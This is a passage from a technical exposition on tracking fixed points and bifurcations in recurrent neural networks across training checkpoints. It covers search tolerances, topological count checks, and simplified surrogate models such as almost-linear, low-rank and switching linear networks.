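Tracking a network through training also requires deciding which fixed point at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. Matching each point to the nearest one at the next checkpoint can pair the wrong points. Suppose a network has slow points every 0.1 along a line, and training shifts all of them by 0.08. The point at 0.30 moves to 0.38, and its neighbour moves from 0.20 to 0.28. The method wrongly matches the old point at 0.30 to the new one at 0.28, because 0.28 is closer than 0.38.

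A better method predicts where each point should move. If training changes the update rule at a fixed point by a small amount δ, the fixed point moves by approximately

(I − J)⁻¹ δ

where J is the Jacobian and I the identity matrix. Researchers can start the next search from the predicted position. This works well for small updates, but the prediction becomes unreliable when an eigenvalue approaches 1, which is when a fixed point may be about to disappear.

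In the one-unit network with w = 1.5 and a constant input b, the lower attractor is at −0.65 when b = 0.20. It vanishes at b = 0.2075, but the formula predicts that raising b to 0.21 will only move it to about −0.61. A search at 0.21 would find only a ghost near −0.58, and with a loose cutoff it would report that the attractor had survived. If b rises by 0.001 between checkpoints, a search that accepts speeds of up to 0.01 per step detects the disappearance about 15 checkpoints late, while one that accepts only speeds below 0.0001 detects it at the first checkpoint afterwards. The tolerance therefore also affects when a bifurcation seems to happen, and could make it seem to follow a sudden improvement that it actually preceded.

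If a search misses a fixed point at one checkpoint and finds it at the next, the result can look like a bifurcation that never happened. Suppose a network has 26 fixed points and each search has a 99 per cent chance of finding any one of them. It finds all 26 only 77 per cent of the time, so the count will fluctuate between checkpoints even if the network doesn't change. Some points are much harder to find. If one starting state in 1,000 leads to a certain fixed point, a search from 600 random starting states will miss it 55 per cent of the time.

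More searches help, but they must be repeated at every checkpoint. With 500 starting states and 500 checkpoints, one network needs 250,000 minimisations for each input. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* searched each random network thoroughly, adding candidates until they revealed few new fixed points, where possible, and used a fitted curve to estimate the total number.

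Topology provides a check on these counts. A tanh network with a constant input has an odd number of fixed points, except at a bifurcation or in special cases such as an exact line attractor. In continuous time, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem also implies that fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The flip-flop built from three separate units fits this rule, with 14 even and 13 odd. The 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found don't, with 10 even and 16 odd, so their search must have missed at least seven. This doesn't refute their explanation of how the network switches memories, because they searched only around states that the network visits. But since a search can miss points, a change in the count during training would be poor evidence of a bifurcation.

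Eigenvalues can also wrongly suggest a bifurcation. If training raises w from 0.9 to 0.99 and then lowers it again, the eigenvalue approaches 1 and the network becomes much more sensitive, but no bifurcation occurs. To confirm a bifurcation, researchers need to show that the set of fixed points or cycles, or their stability, differs before and after, and that the difference remains under a stricter cutoff and a larger search.

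### Exact answers in simpler networks

In networks of ReLU units, researchers can avoid the tolerance problem by solving exactly for the fixed point in each linear region. But 40 units allow 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that solved a million regions per second would need 13 days to cover one checkpoint and 17 years to cover 500. SCYFI is much faster but may miss some fixed points.

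*Almost-linear* networks reduce the number of regions by using ReLU in only P of their units and leaving the rest linear. According to *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026), this gives 2^P regions. A network of 40 units with P = 3 has eight, so researchers can describe its activity as a sequence drawn from eight symbols, one for each region. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) report that such networks often match or outperform fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task requires switching between a few modes. Summarizing this work, the Ernst Strüngmann Institute says that slow linear dynamics often hold the memory while the few nonlinear units act as switches.

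However, a good almost-linear network doesn't show that an ordinary network trained on the same task works the same way. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) try to connect a larger network with a smaller one. They prove that reproducing Q isolated fixed points takes at least Q regions, and therefore at least log₂ Q ReLU units. One of their test systems, a chaotic circuit model with five fixed points, needs at least five regions and three ReLU units. Networks this small can be very hard to train directly, so Tamura and Tanaka first train a network with ten ReLU units. They then make selected units linear, which merges neighbouring regions, and stop before two regions with different fixed points would merge. Finally, they retrain the smaller network using the larger one as a guide.

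This procedure recovers minimal networks much more reliably than direct training. The map of regions describes the larger network exactly in the regions its state has visited, while the retrained network shows how small a network can be and still reproduce the larger one's fixed points. Neither shows how the larger network learned. The proof also assumes isolated fixed points, so it doesn't cover an exact line attractor, where the fixed-point equation has more than one solution.

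Low-rank networks have fewer regions for a different reason. In a rank-two network without input, the state stays on a plane, and each unit's switching border is a line across it. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, and 40 lines into at most 821. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, use this to find every fixed point with certainty. For N units and rank R, they need to check at most

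C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,R)

regions, where C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N.

This method directly explains a network that has low rank. When researchers instead fit a low-rank network to the activity of another system, they are analysing a substitute for that system. Pals and colleagues tested their fitting method on simulated data, which in the main test came from a rank-two network. The fitted network recovered that network's oscillation and noise level, which shows that the fitting method works when the data come from a low-rank network, as it assumes.

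Smith and colleagues train a *switching linear* model together with the recurrent network. A small auxiliary network takes the current state as input and outputs an estimate of a nearby fixed point. The switching model then computes the next state using the recurrent network's linear approximation around that point. Training penalises errors on the task, any movement of the recurrent network's state when it starts at an estimated fixed point, and differences between the two models' states. The switching model can then follow whole trajectories accurately without anyone choosing fixed points by hand.

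But these penalties can change the network. On the three-bit flip-flop, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points at the corners of the cube and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU used eight *marginally stable* points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and the points between the corners were marginally stable too. Joint training led to this solution even when it started from the weights of a trained ordinary GRU. On the context task, joint training hardly changed the solution. The switching model therefore describes its partner network well, but researchers have to check separately whether an ordinary network works the same way.

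A successful substitute can be much simpler than the original. In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) started with DynaMix, a forecasting model that combines several almost-linear networks and has about 10,000 parameters. They simplified it step by step to a rule with two parameters, or one if the rule also has to reproduce the recorded data exactly. The one-parameter rule finds the recorded state closest to the present one, looks up the state that followed it, and adds α times the difference between the present state and the closest recorded one. For example, if the present state is 2.1, the closest recorded state is 2 and the next recorded state was 4, then α = 0.5 gives a forecast of 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.05.

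The two-parameter rule's forecasts were highly competitive, which suggests that the task can be done without most of DynaMix's machinery. DynaMix may still use that machinery, and comparing forecasts alone can't show whether it does, because different mechanisms can produce similar forecasts (solution degeneracy). A stronger test would disturb DynaMix's state, or remove some of its units, and check whether the two-parameter rule predicts the effect.

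Simplifying a network by limiting its rank, making most of its units linear or penalising it for being hard to linearise can change the path that training takes. Only a comparison of checkpoints from the simplified network and an ordinary one can show whether the two learn in the same way.
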